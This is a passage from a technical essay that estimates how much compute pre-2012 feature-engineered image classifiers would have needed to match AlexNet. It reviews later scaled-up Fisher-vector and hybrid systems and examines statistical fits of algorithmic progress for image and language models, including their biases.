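Real programs run well below this maximum because the processor spends much of its time waiting for data. Counting the main calculations gives a lower figure:

- Fisher vectors. Comparing 10,000 patches with 1,024 clusters, on 64 numbers each and at about 4 operations per number, takes 2.6 × 10^9 FLOP per image. For 1.26 million images and two types of descriptor, that is 6.6 × 10^15.
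- Classifiers. Each of the 1,000 classifiers made 200 passes over about 2,520 images, half of them examples of its category. With 524,288 weights, 4 operations per weight and two types of descriptor, that is 2.1 × 10^15.

Together these come to about 9 × 10^15 FLOP, not counting the FLOP needed to compute the descriptors or compress the vectors. A reasonable range for the total is 10^16 to 10^17. OpenAI's estimate for one AlexNet, 4.7 × 10^17, is 5 to 50 times as much.

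The NEC-UIUC system used more compute. Lin and colleagues extracted six sets of features, each taking 2 to 15 seconds per image on one 2 GHz core. For 1.2 million images, that is 1.4 × 10^7 to 1.1 × 10^8 core-seconds. In that time, the processors could have done at most 2.3 × 10^17 to 1.7 × 10^18 FLOP. The share of this capacity that the program used is unknown, but 2% to 30% seems plausible, which gives 5 × 10^15 to 5 × 10^17 FLOP.

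Training the classifiers adds 1.4 × 10^16 to 4.2 × 10^16 FLOP. The six feature sets have about 1.18 million numbers per image in total, and training takes five passes over 1.2 million images for each of 1,000 classifiers, at 2 to 6 operations per number. Lin and colleagues spent up to a week on this with 12 eight-core machines, much longer than the computation alone would need, so the processors were mostly waiting for data. The largest feature sets took up 1.37 terabytes each.

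| System | Top-5 error, 2010 test images | Training compute (FLOP) | Compute relative to AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | 28.2% | 2 × 10^16 to 6 × 10^17 | 0.04 to 1.3 |
| Sánchez and Perronnin | 25.7% | 10^16 to 10^17 | 0.02 to 0.2 |
| AlexNet, one network | 17.0% | 4.7 × 10^17 | 1 |

None of these figures includes failed experiments or tuning. SuperVision's 16.4% entry in 2012 would have taken about five times the compute listed for AlexNet, because it averaged five similar networks.

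AlexNet beat Sánchez and Perronnin's system by 8.7 points, but it used considerably more training compute. With 5 to 50 times as much compute, the Fisher vectors might have closed some of that gap. How much is unknown, because nobody ran that experiment for the contest.

The contest results show little about efficiency at accuracies both methods could reach. The Fisher-vector system needed an estimated 10^16 to 10^17 FLOP to reach 25.7% error. AlexNet's full training run used more than that and ended at a much lower error. A smaller network, or AlexNet stopped early, might have reached 25.7% with little compute, but the contest didn't test this. The compute-equivalent gain at that level could therefore have been below 1, meaning that the older method needed less compute.

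The older method also came to need less processor time. Sánchez and Perronnin's two training runs took about 56 core-days. Lin and colleagues' feature extraction alone took at least 160, and perhaps as many as 1,250, and their result on the same images was worse. The processors may have differed somewhat in speed, but probably not by enough to account for the difference. Accuracy thus rose by 2.5 points while processor time fell, a reduction that the contest scores don't show.

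### The distance depends on the target

The 44-fold figure uses Hernandez and Brown's threshold of 79.1% accuracy, which is a top-5 error of 20.9%. ISI's error of 26.2% was 5.3 points above that threshold and 9.8 points above SuperVision's contest score. The older methods were much closer to the threshold than the contest result suggests.

To see how much the choice between these two targets matters, suppose that ISI's error would have fallen as a pure power of compute, C^(−a), with no floor. Reaching a target error e would then take

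$$\left(\frac{26.2}{e}\right)^{1/a}$$

times the compute that ISI used, a quantity nobody has published.

| Exponent a | Extra compute to reach 20.9% | Extra compute to reach 16.4% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | about 10 times | about 110 times |
| 0.05 | about 90 times | about 12,000 times |

The exponents are only illustrations, but moving from the easier target to the harder one in the last two columns roughly squares the multiplier whatever the exponent. If the older method had an error floor of 19%, for example, it would have a finite multiplier at Hernandez and Brown's level but none at the contest score. People who agree about the older method's curve could still disagree about whether the multiplier exists because they are using different AlexNet scores.

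The easier target favours the older method in one respect, because Hernandez and Brown scored a single network on a single crop of each image, whereas ISI combined four types of descriptor. Combining lowered error substantially. Adding colour descriptors reduced Sánchez and Perronnin's error from 32.1% to 25.7%. In the 2010 results that ImageNet published, NEC-UIUC had an error of 34.6% with one encoding and 28.2% with its best combination.

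A comparison of training compute should allow these combinations, since each extra type of descriptor is more of the older method and its compute counts toward the total. It should then also let AlexNet average its predictions over ten crops, which adds no training compute. That gave the 18.2% error mentioned above for one network on the 2012 validation images. ISI's error was about 8 points higher, so a fair target is probably somewhat below 20.9%.

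### Best results by date

The record shows that at least one feature-engineered system had reached a given error by a given date, so the lowest error the method can reach is no higher than that. For the 2010 test images, Sánchez and Perronnin's result puts this limit at 25.7% or lower. The contests don't show how much lower, because they recorded what each team managed to build in time, not what its method could do with more compute.

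Many of the teams' obstacles were ordinary engineering problems. Lin and colleagues tried a standard program for training linear classifiers on a simplified feature set of 80 gigabytes, and after two weeks it had produced nothing useful. Sánchez and Perronnin couldn't train on their uncompressed 262,144-number vectors in a reasonable time because reading the data took so long. Compressing the vectors solved that, and the larger vectors cut the error by almost ten points. Before that change, a researcher could easily have mistaken the storage problem for a limit of Fisher vectors.

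A team with a contest deadline also had little reason to train one fixed recipe at ten sizes and plot the results. Adding another descriptor or adjusting how the classifiers' scores were combined made more sense, and the 2012 entries are full of such adjustments. Small gains from them are some evidence of how much one more late adjustment helped, but weak evidence of what a much larger codebook or much denser sampling would have done.

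Nobody scaled up a Fisher-vector system a thousandfold. A run of that size would have taken about 19 years on Sánchez and Perronnin's machine, although they noted that both training steps could easily be split across many machines. The slow progress from 2010 to 2012 is at most a plateau over the range of compute that was tried. For the best documented Fisher-vector system, that range probably ended below the compute AlexNet used.

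## Later experiments that pushed older-style methods further

After 2012 most vision researchers moved to convolutional networks. A few kept enlarging or modifying the older methods, often because simpler systems are easier to analyse. Their results extend the record of the older methods' accuracy beyond the contests. The targets for these methods are AlexNet's single-crop top-5 accuracy of 79.1% and the 83.6% it achieved in the 2012 contest without extra training data.

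### Larger Fisher vectors

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built new test sets to check whether years of reusing the old ones had inflated published scores. They tested mostly neural networks, but also wrote a Fisher-vector system that used SIFT and colour descriptors, and trained it with three codebook sizes. These are the Fisher-vector system's scores on the original 2012 validation images, where AlexNet had 56.5% top-1 and 79.1% top-5 accuracy.

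| Clusters in the codebook | Top-1 accuracy | Top-5 accuracy | Top-5 gain over previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 21.2% | 41.3% | |
| 64 | 28.3% | 49.9% | 8.6 points |
| 256 | 35.1% | 55.7% | 5.8 points |

The codebook grows fourfold at each step. The top-5 gains shrink, while the top-1 gains stay almost the same (7.1 points, then 6.8). Three results are too few to show which trend will continue. If each further top-5 gain is again two-thirds of the one before, accuracy levels off near 68%. If the error instead keeps falling as a power of codebook size, at the rate of the last step, the system reaches 79.1% with about 1.2 million clusters, 4,700 times as many.

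Neither extrapolation is strong evidence about Fisher vectors in general, because this implementation was weak. Recht and colleagues warned that its top-5 accuracy was 17 points below the published 2012 results, and that no public code reproduced those results. By 2013, a better-tuned recipe with the same kinds of descriptor and numbers of clusters scored about 64% with 16 clusters and 73% with 256 on the 2010 test images. Those images are only about one point easier, judging by AlexNet's scores on both sets. So the tuned system with 16 clusters beat the untuned one with 256, and with 256 clusters it exceeded the supposed limit of 68%.

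With the tuned recipe, a 16-fold increase in clusters cut the error by a quarter, from 36% to 27%. If another 16-fold increase cut the error by another quarter, it would be about 20%, roughly AlexNet's level on these images. Sánchez and Perronnin's largest system was about that size, with a million numbers per image, and its error was 25.7%. This is probably the best evidence that enlarging Fisher vectors brought diminishing returns. The comparison isn't clean, though, because their system used an earlier recipe and part of its extra length came from dividing the image into regions.

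The way Fisher vectors were implemented clearly affected their accuracy. In *Deep Fisher Networks for Large-Scale Image Classification*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman reached 76.4% on the 2010 test images with ordinary Fisher vectors, which they used as a baseline for a deeper system. With SIFT alone, their baseline scored 68.5% with 82,000 numbers per image, while Sánchez and Perronnin had scored 67.9% with 524,000. One difference was that Simonyan and colleagues added each patch's position to its descriptor, which preserves some of the image's layout without a separate vector for every region.

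### A plateau that a square root removed

Another way to enlarge the older pipeline is to sample more patches from each image. The table gives results for Fisher vectors with SIFT descriptors on PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of about 10,000 images in 20 categories. The score is mean average precision, which measures how well a system ranks images that contain an object above those that don't.

| Patches per image | Plain Fisher vectors | With power normalization |
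|---|---|---|
| 250 | 51.1% | 52.9% |
| 1,000 | 55.8% | 58.1% |
| 2,300 | 57.0% | 60.3% |
| 9,200 | 57.3% | 61.8% |

Power normalization replaces each entry of the vector with the square root of its absolute value and keeps the original sign. The last fourfold increase in patches adds 1.5 points with this step but only 0.3 without it, so the unnormalized score seems to level off at about 57%. This is probably because a Fisher vector treats patches as independent, which becomes less accurate as more patches are sampled and they overlap heavily. The square root partly compensates for this error.

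Even with the correction, the gains shrink as the number of patches grows. Going from 250 to 1,000 patches added 5.2 points, while the last fourfold increase added 1.5. The gains must eventually stop because an image of fixed resolution contains a limited number of distinct patches.

### More labelled examples

In *Do We Need More Training Data?*, Zhu, Vondrick and colleagues (2015) studied object detectors, which locate objects as well as name them. The detectors used features that recorded the directions of brightness changes, much as SIFT does. They learned templates over these features from labelled examples. Each template was a pattern of weights for one typical appearance of the object.

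Zhu and colleagues found that performance levelled off quickly, at about 10 templates and 100 positive examples per template, even though they had guarded against overfitting and atypical examples. When they built templates from shared parts, which let the detector form combinations absent from the training data, it performed significantly better with the same features. The plateau therefore came from how the detector used its features, which adding examples or templates of the same kind would not have revealed.

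Fisher vectors show no such early plateau on SUN 397, a dataset of scene images in 397 categories. With SIFT and colour descriptors, top-1 accuracy was 21.1% with 5 training images per category, 29.1% with 10, 37.4% with 20 and 47.2% with 50. Accuracy rose by 7 to 8 points per doubling of the training images. ImageNet already has almost 1,300 training images per category, so gains at 50 images are weak evidence about how much a larger ImageNet would help Fisher vectors.

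### Random patches and kernels

Several groups tested methods without learned features on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training images in 10 categories. Results on CIFAR-10 don't transfer directly to ImageNet, but the experiments take little enough compute that researchers can test a method at different sizes.

Recht and colleagues built features from randomly chosen image patches and used the labels only to train a classifier on those features. Raising the number of features from 32,000 to 256,000 improved accuracy from 83.3% to 84.2%, or from 85.0% to 85.6% when they added altered copies of the training images. Adding the copies helped more than the eightfold increase in features. An early convolutional network scored 88.5% on the same test.

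Thiry, Belilovsky and colleagues (2021), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Patches in Deep Convolutional Kernels Methods*, made much better use of each patch. Their system builds a dictionary of random patches from the training images and rescales them so that common patterns, such as smooth changes in brightness, don't dominate the comparison. For every position in a new image, it records which 40% of the dictionary patches are most similar to the patch there. It then pools these records over regions and passes them to a linear classifier.

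This system scored 85.6% with 10,000 patches, matching Recht and colleagues' best result with about a twenty-fifth as many features. Using 60,000 patches raised the score by 1.1 points, to 86.7%. Replacing the linear classifier with one with a single hidden layer raised accuracy to 88.5%, close to the 89.1% that Thiry and colleagues list for AlexNet on CIFAR-10. When they used random noise in place of real patches, accuracy fell to 78.6%. So the dictionary, like the codebook of a Fisher vector, depends on the training images but not on their labels.

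They also applied the method to ImageNet, where it beat every earlier method they counted as having no learned representation. They presented this as a new baseline for such methods, a much weaker claim than matching AlexNet.

Kernel methods reached higher accuracy on CIFAR-10. *Kernel Regression with Infinite-Width Neural Networks on Millions of Examples* (2023) reports 91.2%, above the AlexNet figure in Thiry and colleagues' comparison. The kernel is derived from what a neural network would compute if its layers were infinitely wide. The researchers added altered copies of the training images, expanding the set 20-fold to about a million, and split the calculation across many machines. In other experiments they used up to five million examples, about a hundred times as many as earlier work with such kernels.

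This partly answers the objection that a kernel method has nothing left to compute once it has used all the labelled images. Altered copies of those images add equations to solve without requiring more labels, although each copy adds less information than a new photograph would. However, a kernel derived from a deep network takes its structure from the competing method, so it isn't a feature-engineered method of the 2012 kind, even though it doesn't adapt its features to the labels. The image experiments used CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, so their scores can't be compared with 79.1%.

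### A second Fisher layer

Simonyan and colleagues came closest to the 79.1% mark with SIFT and Fisher vectors. They noticed that the older pipeline resembled a very shallow network and asked what would happen if they made it deeper.

Their Fisher network first computes a separate Fisher vector for each of roughly 10,000 small, overlapping windows, instead of one for the whole image. With 512 clusters and descriptors of 80 numbers, each vector has 81,920 entries, which would be impractical to store for every window. The network therefore compresses each vector to 1,000 numbers, using one linear classifier for each ImageNet category. It joins the results from neighbouring windows, compresses them again to 256 numbers and uses these as new descriptors. A second Fisher encoding combines the new descriptors into one vector for the whole image, and a final set of linear classifiers uses that vector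 to make the guesses.

Simonyan and colleagues thus used the labels to train a middle stage of the system as well as the last one. They trained the stages one after another, so training a later stage could not correct the earlier ones as it does under backpropagation. The table gives top-5 accuracy on the 2010 test images.

| Representation | SIFT only | SIFT and colour |
|---|---|---|
| First layer, an ordinary Fisher vector | 68.5% | 76.4% |
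| Second layer | 71.4% | 77.7% |
| Both layers together | 73.7% | 79.2% |

The Fisher network would just miss the 79.1% target, which is for the 2012 validation images. The last figure comes from the easier 2010 images, and allowing about one point for the difference gives around 78% on the 2012 images. On the 2010 images, AlexNet scored 81.7% without averaging over crops, 2.5 points above the Fisher network, and 83.0% with averaging. AlexNet also trained on altered copies of the images, which Simonyan and colleagues did not use, so some of the 2.5-point gap may come from that rather than from the features.

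Training took about a day on 200 processor cores. At the speed assumed for Sánchez and Perronnin's machine, those cores could have performed at most

$$200 \times 86{,}400 \text{ seconds} \times 2.5 \times 10^9 \times 8 \approx 3.5 \times 10^{17} \text{ FLOP}$$

This is about three-quarters of OpenAI's estimate for AlexNet, and the actual number was probably well below the maximum. But newer processors could do more per second, and the quoted time excludes computing the SIFT descriptors and may also exclude the colour features. The two systems probably needed similar amounts of compute, within a factor of several. Simonyan and colleagues described theirs as needing less computation to train.

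They tried only one additional layer, so the experiment doesn't show whether a third would have helped as much as the second.

### Fixed filters with a network on top

A scattering transform passes an image through fixed wave-shaped filters of several sizes and orientations, discards the sign of the responses, and filters and averages them again. It is mathematically related to SIFT. Thiry and colleagues put its top-5 accuracy on ImageNet at about 45% when only the classifier is learned, far below the accuracy of a good Fisher vector.

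But the scattering transform's accuracy rises steeply when the stages after it can learn. *Scattering Networks for Hybrid Representation Learning* (2018) reports results comparable to AlexNet's from a scattering transform followed by a small encoder that applies the same learned weights at every position, and then fully connected layers. *Scaling the Scattering Transform* (2017) reports 88.6% accuracy on the 2012 validation images when the transform is followed by a ten-layer residual network, a later type of convolutional network in which shortcuts carry information past some of the layers. In the same comparison, AlexNet scored 80.1%, and an 18-layer residual network that learned all its filters scored 88.8%.

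So fixed filters in the first layers can keep the details needed for AlexNet-level recognition. The scattering transform in these experiments keeps 651 numbers at each of 28 × 28 positions, or about 510,000 per image. That is almost as many as Sánchez and Perronnin used for SIFT, but the scattering transform preserves much more of the image's layout.

Fixed filters have still not matched learned ones at higher levels of accuracy. A 200-layer residual network had already reached 94.2%, and *Efficient Hybrid Network* (2022) reports that a significant gap between hybrids and fully trained networks remained after several further attempts. If fixed filters do limit accuracy here, the limit is well above either AlexNet score.

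### Learned patches, pooled the old way

Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, kept the older pipeline's practice of ignoring where things are in an image but used learned features. Their BagNet is a modified 50-layer residual network that examines small patches separately and combines the evidence for each category, regardless of how the patches are arranged.

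BagNet matched AlexNet with patches of 17 × 17 pixels and reached 87.6% top-5 accuracy with patches of 33 × 33. These patches were about the same size as those Simonyan and colleagues used for SIFT, which were 24 × 24 pixels, computed at several scales. A system can therefore match AlexNet without using the overall layout of the image.

Brendel and Bethge suggested that deep networks had improved on earlier bag-of-features systems mostly through better fine-tuning, and less through a different decision strategy. They may be right about the strategy, since the older pipeline also added up local evidence. But this doesn't imply that somebody could have tuned a SIFT system to 87.6%, because BagNet describes each patch using many layers trained on the labels, which the older pipeline lacked.

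A convolutional layout alone doesn't supply that part either. Thiry and colleagues cite a top-1 accuracy of about 20% for convolutional networks whose weights stayed random, compared with 56.5% for the trained AlexNet in Recht and colleagues' tests.

### Which changes count as scaling the older method

Whether any of these systems takes the older method past AlexNet depends on how much it may learn from the labels.

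| System | What the labels train | Top-5 accuracy | Reaches 79.1%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scattering without learned features | Classifier | about 45% | No |
| Recht and colleagues' Fisher vectors, 256 clusters | Classifier | 55.7% | No |
| Simonyan and colleagues' ordinary Fisher vectors | Classifier | 76.4% (2010 images) | No |
| Simonyan and colleagues' Fisher network | A middle stage and the classifier | 79.2% (2010 images) | Probably just short |
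| Scattering with a ten-layer residual network | Everything above the fixed filters | 88.6% | Yes |
| BagNet, 33-pixel patches | Everything | 87.6% | Yes |

The last two also pass AlexNet's contest score of 83.6%.

On a narrow reading, only scaling in Hernandez and Brown's sense counts, meaning a larger system plus some tuning. The best result is then 76.4%, about four points short of AlexNet-level accuracy on the same images. Denser patches, and apparently longer vectors, brought diminishing returns, so accuracy could plausibly level off in the high seventies. But the evidence for a ceiling is weak. None of these experiments tested a well-tuned Fisher-vector system with more than a million numbers per image. Better recipes had also raised the older method's accuracy on the 2010 images from 71.8% in the contest to 76.4%, a larger gain than it would still need to match AlexNet. It is unclear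 how many more such improvements would count as "some tuning".

Under a broader reading, the older method can add layers, and the Fisher network is the obvious test case. There are decent arguments for including it. It used SIFT and Fisher vectors throughout and didn't need backpropagation, and researchers had already used classifier scores as image features before 2012, so a team that had never heard of AlexNet could have built it. But its middle stage learns about 82 million weights from the labels (1,000 classifiers with 81,920 weights each), more than the whole of AlexNet, and Simonyan and colleagues added that stage in explicit analogy with deep networks. Because so much is trained before the final classifier, the Fisher network is close to feature-engineered, but not strictly so.

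The more extensive hybrids are easier to classify as mostly the newer method with one older component. Scattering with a residual network and BagNet both learn their intermediate features by backpropagation. *Deep FisherNet for Object Classification* (2016) trains a Fisher-vector layer and a convolutional network together by backpropagation, which improved on both a plain Fisher vector and a plain convolutional network on PASCAL VOC. Calling this a scaled-up Fisher vector would remove the older method's accuracy ceiling only by redefining the method.

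These hybrids help locate the weakness of the 2012 pipeline. One with fixed filters at the bottom still reached 88.6% accuracy, and one that pooled features without regard to layout reached 87.6%. No experiment kept both restrictions, so the combination could still be worse than either alone. But the most likely source of any ceiling is the lack of label-trained features in the middle of the pipeline. For the narrow reading, the open question is whether a much larger codebook, built without labels, could eventually make up for that.

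The multiplier depends heavily on what counts as the older method. If only larger versions of the ordinary pipeline count, the compute-equivalent gain at 79.1% may be anything from moderate to undefined. If the Fisher network counts, an older method came within about a point of that accuracy with roughly as much compute as AlexNet, and the gain there is probably no more than several times above or below 1. Even if the Fisher network counts, there is no number for the contest score of 83.6%, because Simonyan and colleagues' network fell more than four points short and they did not train a larger one.

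## Statistical fits across many published systems

Nobody has trained a feature-engineered system large enough to show whether it reaches AlexNet's accuracy, but a statistical model can produce a compute multiplier without one. Researchers fit a single formula to the published results of many systems, along with each system's date, compute and dataset, then use it to calculate how much compute a given accuracy would have needed in a given year. The answer depends heavily on the formula, which may assume from the start that the older method's accuracy has no ceiling.

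### A model of ImageNet accuracy

Erdil and Besiroglu's fit, mentioned earlier for its halving time of nine months, covers 124 ImageNet models. It describes top-1 accuracy P as

$$P = \sigma(\beta_1 + \beta_{\text{year}}\, t + \beta_{\text{data}} \ln D) \times \sigma(\alpha_1 + \alpha_{\text{year}}\, t + \alpha_{\text{compute}} \ln C)$$

where D is the number of training images, C is training compute and t is the number of years since 2012. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. The first factor is the data term and the second is the compute term. Because both are below 1, accuracy is always lower than either of them, so no amount of compute fully makes up for a shortage of data.

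Time enters both terms as a steady yearly drift. In the compute term, the fitted coefficients are 0.159 for a year and 0.154 for the logarithm of compute. One year of progress therefore has the same effect as multiplying compute by e^(0.159/0.154), or 2.8, so the compute needed halves about every 8 months. Erdil and Besiroglu also refitted the model to many random resamples of the data, and the average halving time was 8.95 months, with a 95% confidence interval from 3.55 to 25.4. The drift in the data term is much less certain. They estimated that better algorithms increase the effective size of a dataset by about 38% a year, but the interval runs from −47% to 134%.

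Shapley values, a method from game theory, divide the credit for past improvements by averaging each factor's contribution over every order in which the factors could have been added. By this method, algorithms account for 65% of the improvement from AlexNet to ResNet-50 and compute for the other 35%. For later pairs of models, algorithms' share is often closer to a third. None of these comparisons covers the step from feature-engineered systems to AlexNet.

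Erdil and Besiroglu knew that a constant yearly drift was a simplification. A separate efficiency level for each year would have been more realistic, but they had too few models, most of them recent, to estimate it well. They warned against reading their results as evidence that the pace had been constant.

### Why the halving time depends on the target

Erdil and Besiroglu also calculated how the halving time varies with the target accuracy. The table's first two columns give their results. The last column applies their coefficients to a 2012 method trained on AlexNet's dataset.

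| Top-1 target | Halving time (months) | Compute needed in 2012 (60% target = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 7.72 | 1 |
| 70% | 7.46 | about 70 |
| 80% | 6.71 | about 125,000 |
| 84% | 5.35 | about 590 million |
| 88% | 0.67 | no solution |

The last column grows so quickly because of the data term. At AlexNet's dataset size it is about 0.856 in 2012, so the model has a ceiling there. Even with unlimited compute, a 2012 method trained on those images would not get past 85.6%. Writing S for the data term and solving for compute gives

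$$C(p) \propto \left(\frac{p}{S - p}\right)^{1/0.154}$$

The exponent is about 6.5, and S plays the same part as the ceiling in the invented example earlier.

The ceiling also explains the falling halving times, though less directly. S drifts upward along with the compute term, and a higher S reduces the compute requirement far more for targets just below it. For example, raising S from 0.856 to 0.870 cuts the compute needed for 60% accuracy by a factor of 1.4 and the compute needed for 84% by a factor of about 59. If S stayed constant, the drift in the compute term would cut the requirement by the same proportion at every target, and every row would show a halving time of about 8 months.

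The appendix with the halving times doesn't state a dataset size or a starting year. The calculation can't use AlexNet's 1.28 million images from 2012 onward, because the 88% target would then have no starting value. It must assume either more images or a later start, by which time the drift had raised the data term above 0.88. A halving time of 0.67 months would mean that the compute needed fell about 250,000-fold in a year. Algorithms didn't improve nearly that fast, so the figure probably means that the target had only just come within the model's reach.

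In a plain-language summary of the work, Epoch AI explains that difficult targets are a problem because early models "might need arbitrary amounts of compute" to match the best current ones. This is close to saying that the multiplier may not exist. But the formula's ceiling depends only on the year and dataset size, so every method from the same year trained on the same amount of data shares it. The formula therefore cannot represent a Fisher-vector system that levels off at 60% while a convolutional network trained on the same images in the same year keeps improving.

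The paper also gives AlexNet's performance as "36.7 top-1 accuracy", which could confuse a reader trying to locate AlexNet in the table. This is almost certainly the error rate, because the appendix puts AlexNet's top-1 accuracy at around 63%. Even 63% is higher than Hernandez and Brown's level, which corresponds to a top-1 accuracy of about 56.5%.

### Running the fit back to 2010

The formula can be evaluated for years before 2012 as easily as for later ones. With the data term held fixed, a method from two years before AlexNet would need

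$$e^{2 \times 0.159/0.154} \approx 8$$

times AlexNet's compute to match it. Erdil and Besiroglu's confidence interval for the halving time turns this into a range from about 2 to about 110. Eight times OpenAI's estimate for AlexNet is about 4 × 10^18 FLOP, or roughly 6 to 190 times what Lin and colleagues' 2010 contest system used.

The eightfold figure for 2010 is an extrapolation, so it can't serve as a measured row above AlexNet in Hernandez and Brown's table. It is finite because the formula assumes that efficiency changed smoothly through 2012. In fact, no 2010 method reached AlexNet's accuracy with any amount of compute. With the data term still held fixed, the same formula implies that a 2002 method would need about 30,000 times AlexNet's compute and a 1992 method about a billion times. At a target of 63%, it gives a finite answer for any year, including years when no existing method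 could plausibly have used that much compute.

The backward fit can be compared with the contest record. Krizhevsky and colleagues list top-1 accuracies on the 2010 test images of 62.5% for AlexNet and 52.9% for Lin and colleagues' system. If we start from AlexNet's score, go back two years and use the range of compute estimated for the older system, the formula predicts 47% to 58%. The real score is near the middle of that range, which mildly supports the smooth drift. But with no drift the prediction would be 53% to 63%, so the compute estimate is too rough for this to be much of a test. Also, a curve that passes through 52.9% at the compute Lin and colleagues used could still level off before 62.5%.

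### The same approach for language models

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, adapted the approach to text. They collected published results for 231 language models and scored each model by its loss on one of three standard collections of text. Their formula is

$$L = A\,(N e^{\nu t})^{-\alpha} + B\,(D e^{\delta t})^{-\beta}$$

where L is the loss, N is the number of parameters (the weights that training adjusts), D is the amount of training text and t is the number of years since a reference date. A larger model reduces the first term and more text reduces the second. Each year, better algorithms do as much as multiplying the parameters by e^ν and the text by e^δ. Compute is approximately 6ND, so ν and δ add up to one rate for compute. The compute needed for a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.5 to 14.3.

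This formula has no floor because Ho and colleagues left out the irreducible loss. They could not estimate it well from their data, and they found that including it hardly changed the halving time. The omission is reasonable for measuring the pace of progress, but it means the formula cannot show whether older methods have a ceiling. Under the formula, a model from any year can reach any positive loss given enough parameters and text, even a loss lower than the text's own unpredictability allows.

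They tried around 90 versions of the model, including some that let the exponents α and β vary, for instance over time, so that the gain depends on scale. These versions explained 88% to 91% of the variation in held-out results, compared with about 91% for the preferred version. So the data barely distinguish progress that saves the same proportion of compute at every scale from progress that saves more at large scales, although the two can give very different multipliers when extrapolated.

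Extending the trend from 2014 to 2023 gives a total gain of about 22,000. Physical training compute grew about a million-fold over the same years, so effective compute, the product of the two, grew about 22 billion-fold. Ho and colleagues called this extrapolation naive and noted that their data contain no gain of 22,000, or even 10,000. They didn't expect one, because early researchers are unlikely to have trained their models on very large amounts of compute. As with AlexNet, nobody has run the older method at the scale a forward measurement would need.

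Direct comparisons over shorter periods give roughly similar rates of progress, but the rate depends on the target. Ho and colleagues looked for later models that matched earlier ones with less compute. They found that the compute needed to match GPT-2 halved every 5.9 months, while the compute needed to match Megatron-LM, another language model from 2019, halved every 14.9 months.

Ho and colleagues also estimated the gain from the transformer, the design behind nearly all recent language models and the closest thing in their data to a change of paradigm. They added a constant that lowers a transformer's predicted loss by the same percentage at every size, and the best fit was 4.6%. Because the fitted loss falls so slowly with compute, an older design would need 7.2 times as much compute to make up the difference, with an interval from 3.3 to 45.7. At a compute budget a thousand times smaller,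 the estimate is still 6.6. It changes so little because of how the constant enters the formula, so it isn't evidence that the transformer saved the same proportion of compute at every scale. Ho and colleagues noted that older designs can be more efficient than transformers at small scales.

Refitting the model to the 127 systems that were not transformers gave a central halving time of 8.8 months, but the interval ran from −30.6 to 34.8 months. A negative halving time means that the compute needed was growing. These data were too sparse to show whether the older designs were improving at all. When a fit covers a change of method, much of its apparent precision may therefore come from assuming that one trend describes both the old and new methods.

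### When better algorithms change how much compute people use

Researchers may choose different amounts of compute and data when they have a better algorithm. *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) shows how this can distort the fits.

The formula in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* assigns the same algorithmic quality to every laboratory in a given year, although some are ahead of others. If the laboratories with the best algorithms also use the most data, the fit attributes the effect of their better algorithms to the data and overestimates β, the benefit of more data. The rate of progress in data efficiency, δ, is the second term's yearly rate of decline divided by β, so overestimating β makes progress look slower than it was.

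The bias can also go the other way. A laboratory with a much better algorithm may be able to release the leading model with a modest dataset and have no reason to pay for a larger one. Good algorithms would then go with small datasets, and the fit would underestimate β and overestimate the rate of progress. Whitfill proved, under fairly mild conditions, that the bias in the estimated rate always has the opposite sign to the covariance between dataset size and unobserved algorithmic quality. He thinks the sign of that covariance is hard to know.

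He also simulated the effect with the actual dates and dataset sizes from the 2024 study. With a true rate of 45% a year, a correlation of 0.5 between dataset size and hidden quality produced an estimate of 16.5%, and a correlation of −0.5 produced 93%. The size of these errors depends on how much hidden quality varies between laboratories, which he had to assume.

β is around 0.37 in experiments that hold the algorithm fixed, but about 0.04 in Ho and colleagues' fit. If the experimental value is right and nothing else changes, the fit overstates the rate of progress by a factor of about nine. Whitfill calls this very much a first-pass argument, since the two values could differ for many other reasons. Ho and colleagues had already suggested one, which is that most of their models used between 4 × 10^17 and 10^22 FLOP, and over much of that range scaling laws with quite different exponents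 have similar slopes.

The rate is in the exponent, so a ninefold error in it produces a much larger error in the total. If the correction applied to the whole estimate, the 22,000-fold gain would become 22,000^(1/9), or about 3. That is probably too severe, since Whitfill derived the factor for the data term alone, but it suggests how little the published results constrain a multiplier over a whole decade.

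The image model may have the same bias, because Whitfill's argument applies to almost any estimate that uses compute levels chosen by researchers. The backward multiplier for 2010 would fall from 8 to about 3 if the true compute coefficient were 0.308 instead of 0.154, and would rise to about 60 if it were 0.077. AlexNet's algorithm plausibly influenced how much compute it used, since its training suited graphics cards well, whereas Lin and colleagues' processors spent much of their time waiting for data. Whitfill's preferred remedy is to run experiments that assign compute or algorithms at random.

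### A common scale for models that share no test

A fit like Erdil and Besiroglu's needs a test on which both old and new systems get informative scores. Many tests don't last that long. A 2019 language model scores close to zero on a recent mathematics test, and recent models get nearly full marks on the tests of 2019. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, linked the tests through models that had taken several of them. They used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests and fitted

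$$\text{score} = \sigma(a_b\,(C_m - D_b))$$

Here C_m is the capability of model m (in this subsection, C does not mean compute), D_b is the difficulty of test b, and a_b sets how sharply scores on that test rise with capability. A model scores 50% on a test whose difficulty equals its capability. If models X and Y both have scores on one test, and Y and Z both have scores on another, the fit can compare X with Z even though they have no test in common.

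The scale by itself contains no compute. To get a multiplier, Ho and colleagues assumed that capability rises in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute F:

$$C_m = k \ln F + b$$

Better algorithms raise b but not the slope k. The estimate of k comes from comparing models of different sizes within a family trained by the same recipe, which keeps algorithmic progress out of the slope and avoids some of the difficulty Whitfill describes. Three families of Meta's LLaMA models gave an average k of 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year. Across the three families, the plausible range for this factor was 1 to 50.

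*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) finds a similar rate using a different measure of capability: the length of software task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. The paper implies a gain of about 3.5 times a year, with an interval from 2 to 37, and also takes its slope from only two families of models.

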